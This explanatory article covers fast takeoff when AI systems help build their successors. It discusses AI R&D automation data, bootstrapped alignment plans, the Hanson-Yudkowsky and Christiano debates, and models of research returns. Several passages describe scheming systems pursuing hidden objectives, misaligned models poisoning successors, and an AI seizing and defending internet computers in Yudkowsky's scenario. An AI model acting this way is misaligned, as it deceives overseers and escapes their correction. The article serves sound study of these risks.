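# Fast takeoff in AI systems that help build their successors

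## How an AI system that helps build its successor could outrun its overseers

AI companies use their AI systems to help make the next ones. The systems write training code, run experiments and look for mistakes in each other's work. Bootstrapping means using each AI system to help build, train or check its successor. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI systems improve themselves or build better successors, whether or not people still take part.

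In a fast takeoff, the loop in which each AI system helps build its successor would speed up until advances that would once have taken years took months or less. The danger is that the overseers of AI development (laboratory staff, outside evaluators and governments) would learn of a harmful change too late to correct or stop it.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as quoted by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper in *Good Machine, Nice Machine,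 Superintelligent*. Later quotations sometimes omit this condition. Good's argument leaves open how much better each machine is than the last and how long each redesign takes, and the improvements could shrink with every round until they are almost nothing.

Much of the present debate is an attempt to fill that gap with evidence. In a joint position paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that automating AI research could set off a fast takeoff, and that governments have to prepare before one begins. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported the paper on 28 September as a warning from the field's pioneers. The paper contains no new experiment.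 Its authors call their evidence preliminary and in places mixed, and some of them wrote the studies it relies on.

### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Engineers start making one with pretraining, in which they feed a neural network an enormous amount of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers so that it gets a little better at predicting the next fragment of text. A large training run can last three months or more.

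The resulting base model stores a great deal of knowledge but follows instructions poorly, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at a task, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods and newer ones in which a model generates its own practice problems.

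Researchers run experiments at every stage. Before committing months of computing to a large run, they test changes on small models and extrapolate from the results. Once the new system exists, staff evaluate what it can do and whether it behaves as they intended. Employees also start using it in their work before the public can, including to build its successor.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes which of these steps AI systems already carry out. In May 2026, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage at the start of 2025. An automated reviewer reads each proposed change before it is added. Claude also runs experiments towards goals set by others. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of speeding up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup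 in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training.

People still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. The evidence that AI systems are catching up at these decisions is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

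### The loop

Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems add to the labour available for AI research, and that labour produces better systems. Better systems add labour because they can do more of the research tasks, do them faster and run in many copies at once.

Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from GovAI, the research centre where Chan works. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single company could run 2 million to 200 million automated researchers if expert-level systems cost no more to run than present ones. OpenAI's computers can generate on the order of 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, or fragments of text, in a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10<sup>5</sup> tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one working day. Dividing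 the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and the range allows for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that the company devotes all its capacity for running models to research. More importantly, it assumes expert-level systems, and today's systems still fail at some tasks that experienced researchers can finish.

Older technologies have also helped improve themselves. Better chips, for instance, run better chip-design software. On this account, AI may differ in the share of the work it speeds up. While people do most of the research, a better tool speeds up only a small part of it. As AI systems take over more tasks, each improvement speeds up a larger part of the research that produces the next one.

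The loop can run through hardware or software, and it runs much faster through software. More and better chips depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, while a better training method, or a more efficient way to run a model on existing chips, can go into use almost immediately. Researchers therefore worry most, in the near term, about a software intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff driven by better algorithms, data and code, with no growth in the stock of chips. Even software has a generation time, which is the time between one system and the improved system it helps make. Long training runs lengthen it, and the philosopher Toby Ord has modelled how far such delays limit a takeoff. Developers can avoid part of the delay by training an existing model further instead of starting again.

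### Assistance, acceleration and self-sustaining acceleration

Discussions of the loop often conflate three claims. The most modest is that AI assists research, and the figures on code establish it.

The same figures are much weaker evidence for the further claim that AI accelerates research. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines and ignores their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company suspects that the true figure was somewhat lower. Both numbers concern uplift, which is how much more work a person gets done with AI help. Progress in AI can speed up by much less. If coding takes half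 the time of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still needs 55% of its old time, so it finishes less than twice as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already seen this effect, as human review became a bottleneck when the volume of code grew. METR, an independent evaluator, has tried to measure how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress as a whole.

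The strongest claim is that the acceleration would sustain itself, with AI systems continuing to speed up progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. This differs from a one-time gain, where a laboratory works twice as fast with AI help and then stays at that pace for years. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as a necessary condition for a software intelligence explosion. They write that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

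Liu and colleagues distinguish the thing being improved, such as a model or the tools around it, from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes. A fixed improver can produce better agents round after round without getting any better at producing improvements, and a gain in one round does not guarantee a gain in the next. Rising benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that the improver itself is getting better.

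### Bootstrapping as a safety plan

Some of the people who worry about the loop also hope to use it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states the company's aim to "safely build an automated AI researcher". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes bootstrapping central to the long-term plan. If AI ever greatly surpasses people, automated researchers will probably have made human ones obsolete by then, so earlier AI systems that are already aligned, meaning that they pursue the aims their developers intend, would have to align later ones. Containing an untrusted system is no substitute for aligning it, because a contained system might still do poor work on its successor.

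*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sets out such a plan to criticise it. Many copies of the current system, Agent N, work with human researchers on how to align Agent N+1. Together they produce a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. The chain starts from an Agent 0 that must not be scheming, and in principle it leads to systems far beyond what people could check alone.

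Whether overseers can keep up depends on how much more capable each system is than the last, and on how good the first one is. If Agent N+1 is only slightly more capable than Agent N, then Agent N and the people working with it may be able to do the research needed to align it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly relies on overseers having advantages that may let them supervise a moderately stronger system, even if those advantages would fail against a vastly stronger one. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that the first systems to take over this work need not be perfect, provided they are good enough to make their successors better aligned and wiser. It tentatively guesses that, after a good start, such systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with perhaps a month of lead time. It remains unclear how hard it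 is to make a good start.

Such a chain can fail even if none of its AI systems is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues focus on safety assessments that look convincing but are wrong. Nobody can safely release a powerful system to see whether it causes a disaster, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and their judgement of how much it shows is hard to check. Training also rewards AI agents for research that human reviewers approve, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Copies of one model share their training and hence their blind spots, so ten agreeing reports may be worth little more than one. In most sciences later experiments expose such mistakes, but under this plan the mistakes could come to light after the developer has deployed a misaligned system.

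A fast takeoff makes oversight harder because checking each new system takes time. If a laboratory needed six weeks to assess a system properly and a new one arrived every year, staff would have more than ten months to act on what they found. If a new one arrived every month, each system's successor would be ready before the assessment was over. The laboratory would then have to hold systems back, cut the assessment short or let systems it has not finished assessing build their successors.

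The improvement from each system to the next may also grow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, but does not assume that they rise smoothly over calendar time. Automated researchers could supply in a month the effort that people once supplied in years. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), on the governance of systems that companies use internally, considers a system that triples a company's rate of progress in algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency normally improves threefold a year, the company would make three years of gains in one year, a 27-fold improvement. It could then replace the old system with its improved successors and repeat the process.

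One remedy is to use AI to speed up the checking as well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes this, and expects AI to accelerate capability and safety research at roughly similar rates in the foreseeable future, because both involve tasks such as writing experiments and creating datasets. This may not hold, because capability researchers can usually train a model, score it on a benchmark and try again, whereas safety researchers have no equally direct score. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) identifies the same difficulty, and adds that AI could speed up research without speeding up the human and institutional processes around it. Redwood Research, however, suggests that safety work may benefit more than capability work from abundant thinking, as opposed to computing power, and so may need relatively fewer resources as AI advances. Even then, people would rely more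 on AI-written assessments when they had the least time to question them.

### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the case for an unnoticed fast takeoff has five premises:

1. AI systems come to do most AI research.
2. The gains from that research outweigh diminishing returns.
3. Compute, data and slow processes do not hold the loop back.
4. Progress outpaces the detection lag, which is the time between a change in AI capability or behaviour and the moment overseers know of it.
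5. What goes unnoticed in that time cannot be undone later.

The first three together produce a fast takeoff, and adding the other two causes oversight to fail. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow the takeoff: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes that more researchers can't speed up.

Hard-to-automate tasks bear on the first premise. Company records and experiments with AI research agents can support the premise, especially if the agents finish whole projects without close direction. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's count, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. A lasting failure by AI to choose good problems would count against the premise. But Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes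 from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so automating routine work could advance the field considerably. Nobody yet has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would constrain the rest.

Useful evidence about diminishing returns comes from how much extra research effort each past improvement required. Economists summarise this as the returns to research effort, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A fully automated loop accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The research organisation Forethought has used such estimates to study whether AI research can accelerate itself. The estimates may be too high because they come from years in which computing power also grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on more chips.

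The third premise would fail if millions of AI researchers spent their time waiting for chips. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, the limited evidence suggests that a software intelligence explosion is impossible. Reliable extrapolation from small tests would loosen this constraint. Training data could also limit progress. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and learn from automatic checks, but in biology the answers may have to come from slow laboratory work. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence on whether time-consuming processes such as long training runs would be a bottleneck.

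The fourth premise compares the speed of AI progress with the speed of oversight, so evidence about AI progress alone cannot settle it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can understand, monitor and interrupt, but note that a widening gap does not prove that control has become inadequate, because safeguards may have margin to spare. The most telling evidence is therefore how long overseers take to discover that a system has changed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats public use as a partial safeguard, since a product's many users are likely to discover a capability that its developer overlooked. That safeguard is absent when only the developer's staff can use a system. Much of the relevant data exists only inside the companies, and Chan and colleagues judge that present reporting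 laws either cover internal research use inadequately or fail to specify what companies must report. Independent evaluation before internal use, or monitoring that reliably caught changes within days, would weaken the premise.

Irreversibility is the hardest premise to test. A laboratory that finds a fault in a model can often return to an earlier one, but it is harder to reverse what the model has done outside the laboratory or find every flaw it has introduced into later systems. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors, and Anthropic considers it possible that today's rare cases of misalignment would compound from one generation to the next. Experiments in which a hidden fault passed to a successor and survived attempts to remove it would support the premise, while cases in which developers noticed a serious fault late but still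 managed to stop work and repair it would weaken the premise.

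## The dispute over whether a takeoff would come without warning

Good did not say who would own the first ultraintelligent machine or how much notice anyone else would get. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued over both questions in blog posts in late 2008, which they republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They used "foom" to mean a fast takeoff inside a single AI system. Both expected machines to outdo people eventually and to speed up economic growth. They disagreed about whether one project with few resources could go from obscurity to dominance within days or weeks, before the rest of the world could respond.

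### Yudkowsky: gains that feed the improver

Yudkowsky had earlier coined the term "seed AI" for a program that can understand and rewrite its own design. A seed AI could start out much less capable than its programmers, as long as its improvements helped it find further improvements.

Yudkowsky thought that nothing in history had been able to fully redesign the process that produced it. Cats, for example, did nothing to improve natural selection. Human brains produced writing and science, which helped people think better, but the brain itself has barely changed since the invention of farming. In the rare cases where a product did improve the process behind it, as when evolution produced sexual reproduction, a faster era began. A seed AI could keep rewriting every part of the process, so Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect its growth to follow past curves.

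*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses two equations to compare an improver that never changes with one that improves itself. In both, *y* is capability, *t* is time and *m* is a constant. An improver that never changes adds the same amount each year, so *y* = *mt*. If every gain goes back into the improver, capability grows in proportion to its current level, so d*y*/d*t* = *my*. The solution is *y* = e<sup>*mt*</sup>, which is exponential growth, as in compound interest.

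He doubted that an AI would follow even this curve for long. Progress would fade if easy discoveries ran out faster than the AI got better at research, and growth itself would speed up if the AI improved faster than they ran out. People could follow the pace only if the two rates almost exactly balanced, which he thought unlikely.

The equations do not show that a takeoff would be fast, because compound growth can mean a doubling every week or every thirty years, depending on *m*. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that no value of *m* separates slow from fast. Yudkowsky gave no estimate because he expected bottlenecks and sudden insights to make any quantitative model fail.

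Yudkowsky also had reasons to expect sudden jumps. Suppose an AI needs fifty years to make improvements it has already thought of. It could rent far more computers, or take over badly defended ones on the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would become five, and every later improvement would run on all the new machines. He expected a further jump, and the real takeoff, once an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook. Another reader replied that waiting for this skill might give people years or decades of warning. Events so far support the reader's view, since AI systems have acquired research skills one at a time, many of them in products that anyone can try.

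In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the issue as a question about returns, meaning how much further improvement an AI gets when it uses its gains to improve itself. He illustrated the question with a nuclear reactor, though he did not claim that AI must behave like one. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

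In the first artificial reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, *k* reached 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood the physics well enough to calculate beforehand when the reaction would sustain itself, and he withdrew a control rod in small steps. Someone who only extrapolated from the earlier readings would have had no warning. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody understands the design of minds as well as Fermi understood uranium.

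The wait for new chip factories would slow an AI takeoff, much as delayed neutrons slow the chain reaction in a reactor. A system that could improve itself by rewriting its software, or by getting hold of existing hardware, would avoid that wait. This is close to what researchers now mean by a software intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky also described a world in which the returns are too low for any takeoff. If each extra unit of performance takes ten times as much work, a million units of work produce a performance of 6. Adding those 6 units to the original million raises performance to about 6.000003, and further rounds add almost nothing. His main evidence against such low returns was human evolution, in which roughly constant selection pressure produced increasingly capable brains without exponentially more time. He admitted that his short version of this argument was greatly oversimplified,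 and the argument is weak evidence about neural networks. More usefully, he asked researchers to write down explicit return curves that historical data could refute. Later researchers have tried to do this by estimating *r*, the returns to research effort.

If the returns are high, one project could overtake everyone else. Suppose it has a millionth of the world's research capacity but doubles its own every week, while the rest of the world's capacity stays the same. After ten weeks it still has only about a thousandth of the world's capacity, which outsiders could easily overlook, but ten weeks later it catches up. The example works only if rivals can't copy the project's gains. Yudkowsky thought that AI projects with different values would share less than fellow scientists do, and that an AI that had seized computers could defend them against other AIs.

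### Hanson: many small innovations

Hanson asked readers to imagine investing in UberTool, a fictional company that plans to develop a set of tools that improve one another. The company would keep the main improvements to itself and emerge only when it could dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would make such a plan believable.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood better than almost anyone what computers would become, and his team spent years using its tools to improve its tools. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that effective tools require a few big insights and thousands of small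 ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because too little of what the team produced helped it produce more.

Small innovations are also hard to keep secret. Hanson expected the best competitor to pull far ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and to stay closer to the others when firms share standards and can learn from each other's work. He thought no single group had captured all the gains of the farming and industrial revolutions because information leaked more easily then than at the origin of life. A firm that sells nothing in order to protect its secrets also has no sales revenue to reinvest.

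In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2016) recorded, Hanson added that an innovation usually helps within one industry. Google's software advances, for example, gave it a large advantage in its own business but a small one relative to the world economy. He expected intelligence to be similarly fragmented, so an insight in one area would not put an AI ahead in all of them. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he wanted more work on whether single large innovations had ever made a big difference to performance.

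*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* in which he rejects a scenario that starts with a small team whose resources are tiny on a global scale. AI development today looks very different. Several large companies compete at the frontier, employ thousands of researchers and copy much of what works, as Hanson would have predicted. He was less accurate in expecting AI to be fragmented, because the same general model can now write software, prove theorems and review contracts, and an improvement to it often helps with all of these tasks. A company that pulled ahead today would also start with a substantial share of the world's AI chips.

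Hanson argues that a single project is unlikely to pull far ahead of the rest. Even so, in his models of an economy run by machines, world output doubles in anywhere from a month to a year. If all the leading companies accelerated together, none would dominate, but governments and outside evaluators could fall behind all of them.

### Chollet: growing friction

François Chollet, a deep-learning researcher, argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion itself. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) cites him among critics who think that basic constraints or diminishing returns rule out a rapid escape from human understanding and control. Chollet argued that intelligence depends on its environment. A brain achieves things through a body, a culture and other people's tools, so a better brain in the same surroundings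 may achieve little more. He also argued that self-improving systems already exist and that progress gets harder for them over time. Science, for example, produces the instruments and methods that advance it, but as it grows, the easy discoveries run out and researchers spend more effort keeping up with each other.

Yudkowsky's earlier work contains a reply. Science has grown with the same human brains throughout, so we can't infer from its history how fast it would have grown if each discovery had also improved the scientists. A capable agent also looks for ways around whatever is slowing it down, whereas uranium, as Yudkowsky noted, does not push out the control rod that slows its chain reaction.

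Chollet's point about environments seems to apply less to AI research than to most other work, because much of the environment consists of code and experiments that AI systems can already use. His point about friction still applies, because if friction grows faster than the improved systems can overcome it, *r* is below 1 and a fully automated loop slows down. The value of *r* can't be worked out from either man's general argument.

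### Christiano: a weaker version first

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side from Hanson in a 2018 post, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He also proposed a test. According to AI Impacts, a research group, it counts a takeoff as slow if the world economy completes a doubling in four years before its first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% a year, output takes more than 23 years to double.

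"Slow" is relative. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow" only for takeoffs that last decades or centuries, and "fast" for those that last minutes to days. A takeoff could be slow by Christiano's test and still fit years of AI progress into months.

Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of any powerful system is easier to build than the system itself, so it will come first, and that it will have almost as large an effect. Weaker AIs should therefore have begun to transform the economy before anyone builds one that could transform it in a year. Likewise, an AI that improves itself slowly should come before one that does so quickly. Christiano thought that most technologies fit this pattern, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

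Christiano considered the contrast between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans and somewhat less able, yet they have built nothing like a civilisation. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific or economic usefulness, whereas developers try to make every AI system as useful as they can. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

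*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to measuring takeoff by economic output. It argues that humanity could lose the ability to change course before growth picks up, and that this is more likely than the reverse. Output rises only after businesses adopt a technology, which can take years.

The objection matters most if a laboratory keeps the weaker forerunner for its own research. Suppose the laboratory has 5,000 researchers whose work is worth $1 million a year each, and a new system makes them ten times as productive. The extra research would be worth $45 billion a year, which is less than 0.05% of world output even if national accounts recorded all of it. Its main product would be a better AI system that nobody outside the laboratory had seen. DeepMind's programs for the board game Go are a small-scale example. Their playing strength may have risen quite smoothly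 inside the company between 2014 and 2018, but the public saw only a few matches, so the progress looked like sudden leaps.

A forerunner reliably warns only the people who can observe it. Christiano's argument gives a company's staff good reason to expect intermediate systems that they can study. For everyone else, warning depends on whether the company sells such a system, reports on it or lets outsiders test it. The company might also sell a weaker version, which would give the public some warning but understate how far the internal system has advanced.

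*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, turns this possibility into a detailed scenario in which a fictional company uses AI agents to speed up its research. The scenario measures the acceleration with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 3, the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one month as it would in three without AI. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March and about 50 in September, when the company makes almost a year of progress at the old pace every week. In Field and colleagues' summary, AI systems start 2027 by carrying out research tasks under human direction and end up improving themselves faster than people can follow.

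In the scenario, each system follows a weaker one, as Christiano would expect, but the company keeps its best systems internal. Some of its staff find evidence that the most advanced system is misaligned, and the public learns of it only when an insider leaks a memo. The scenario illustrates how the parts of the argument could fit together, but its multipliers are assumptions and forecasts as of April 2025, so they cannot confirm that the loop would accelerate.

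### What AI researchers think

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 AI researchers they invited, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed a list of 14 questions. Participants discussed how they expected AI to speed up AI research, whether they expected an intelligence explosion, whether companies would release the systems involved, and what the risks were and how governments or developers should address them.

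Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Sixteen interviews, however, included technical doubts that growth would be explosive. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Many expected having good ideas to be harder to automate than carrying out experiments. Two thought AI would generate ideas easily but struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

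The clearest split was between researchers at frontier companies, most of whom saw a fairly clear path to automating their work through gradual improvements, and academics, who more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers pointed out that earlier predictions of a dead end had often failed. Both groups also have reasons besides the evidence to hold their views. Academics described a culture of scepticism in which talk of an intelligence explosion could damage a career, and some participants noted that companies have investors to impress.

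Participants also doubted that the public would see the most important systems. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. The paper's abstract gives a broader count, in which 17 of 25 expected advanced coding or research systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use. The most common reason given for keeping models internal was competitive advantage, followed by scarce computing power. Those who expected release cited money, and a startup founder said that laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year and show growing revenue. One forecaster said that keeping very advanced systems wholly internal would itself be a sign of a fast takeoff.

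These numbers cannot be generalised to the whole field. The researchers found some participants by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion" and others through personal recommendations, which favours people who already take the subject seriously. An AI model sorted the answers for several of the main comparisons. The interviews are also more than a year old. Participants were reasoning from systems that could handle software tasks of one to two hours, and later systems can handle far longer ones.

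The same problem affects published criticism. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi argued that sixty years after Good, nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, and that people had designed every major advance in AI architecture. He cited diminishing returns on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where annual gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose almost fivefold. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, which leaves less room for gains as models approach that limit, so the slowdown is weak evidence about research as a whole. The observation that people still chose the goals was stronger, though AI systems have since taken over more of the work.

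In June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa objected in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that more AI-written code shows a helpful technology, rather than "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that the big companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Anthropic had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, which gave readers a reason to be wary of dramatic claims. Giansiracusa was right about code volume, but he left open whether progress would speed up.

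### Whether the danger requires a sudden takeoff

Some gradualists think most of the danger disappears without a sudden takeoff, because no single system would have to be right the first time. Developers could release imperfect systems, watch them fail and fix the problems in the next version, as they have done with chatbots.

Yudkowsky now argues that the danger remains even if progress is gradual. At some point AI systems become too powerful for people to stop if they turn out to be misaligned, and all the safety evidence up to then comes from systems that people could still stop. He asks his critics to suppose that two dozen relevant things change between the two situations. Developers might see early signs of twelve and correctly imagine six more, which leaves six surprises. Taking ten years to reach that point instead of a day gives people more time to prepare, but they still have to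 rely on safety methods in conditions they could not test.

His critics accept that no test removes all the risk, but deny that methods that worked on weaker systems would probably fail on stronger ones. Their analogy is that a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. If AI systems began to scheme well before they could take over, researchers could find and study the scheming and test remedies while mistakes were still survivable. The speed of the takeoff therefore matters after all, because researchers need time to do this work.

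The interviews suggest that many AI researchers worry more about having too little time than about a sudden leap. In 17 of the 25 interviews, participants feared that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. That could happen over several years if companies kept their best systems internal.

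## Forethought's estimate of whether AI research can accelerate itself

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson fitted a return curve, of the kind Yudkowsky had asked for, to AI software. They imagined AI systems taking over every task in AI research while the stock of chips stays the same. Progress then speeds up only if better software multiplies the AI researchers faster than further improvements get harder to find.

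Forethought's simplest illustration measures progress in research papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two researchers on the same chips. Suppose each further doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before. Two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 after that, so progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and the number of researchers becomes infinite after eight months, though physical limits would stop this growth long before then. Progress speeds up whenever the papers required grow by less than a factor of two per doubling, because the number of researchers doubles each time.

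### From Jones's model to a condition for acceleration

Economists use a more general model, which Charles Jones published in 1995. It can explain why growth stayed roughly constant in the 20th century although the number of researchers rose exponentially. Applied to AI software, its main equation is

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1−β</sup>

where *A* is software efficiency, *L* is research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.75, they make progress only about 1.7 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a β of 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. With a β of 0.5, that percentage falls by about 30% each time efficiency doubles.

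While people do the research, *L* depends on hiring. After full automation it depends on the software. If *C* is computing power, then *L* = *CA*, since software that is twice as efficient gets twice as much research out of the same chips. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

and dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency:

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>λ−β</sup>

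With a fixed stock of chips, only *A*<sup>λ−β</sup> can change. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, it falls, and if the two are equal, it stays constant and efficiency grows exponentially.

The returns to research effort, *r*, equal λ/β, so progress accelerates if *r* exceeds 1. Researchers can estimate *r* before anyone automates research. In Jones's original equation, efficiency grows at a steady rate only if λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Under steady growth, *r* is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. If the number of researchers doubles every two years and software efficiency doubles every year, *r* is 2.

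Some papers define *r* differently. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), for example, defines it as the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. Both versions equal 1 when λ = β, but they generally differ elsewhere, so an *r* of 1.5 in one paper may not mean the same as 1.5 in another.

### A worked example

If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.5 (or 1.25 by Ord's definition). Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.25</sup>, or about 1.19, so the next doubling takes about 0.84 times as long. If the first doubling takes a month, the first six take about four months and the next six take six weeks. After all twelve, the software is 4,096 times as efficient as at the start.

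With the two values swapped, *r* is 0.67 and each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the last. The first six doublings take nearly ten months, and the next six take more than two years.

Progress is fast at first even when the feedback loop fades. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency has recently doubled about every six months, so six doublings would normally take three years. An *r* below 1 rules out sustained acceleration, but overseers might still be unable to keep up during the first year.

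They would also struggle to tell early which path they were on. The second doubling takes about 25 days in the accelerating case and 36 in the fading one, and measurements of past progress are much coarser than that 11-day difference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the efficiency of training language models doubled every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 14 months.

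The ratio *r* is also a poor measure of speed. If λ were 0.375 and β were 0.25, *r* would still be 1.5, but each doubling would take about 0.92 times as long as the last, so the acceleration would be much gentler.

### What the historical data show

Eth and Davidson relied mainly on Epoch AI's work on computer vision, where the central estimate of *r* is 1.4 and the 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates in other areas of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability problems. A very rough calculation for algorithms in general gives about 4.

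These figures mostly concern efficiency and leave out new capabilities and improvements made after pretraining. Allowing for both, Eth and Davidson raised their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power had grown throughout the historical period but would stay constant in their scenario. They thought that a software intelligence explosion was reasonably likely but were not confident either way.

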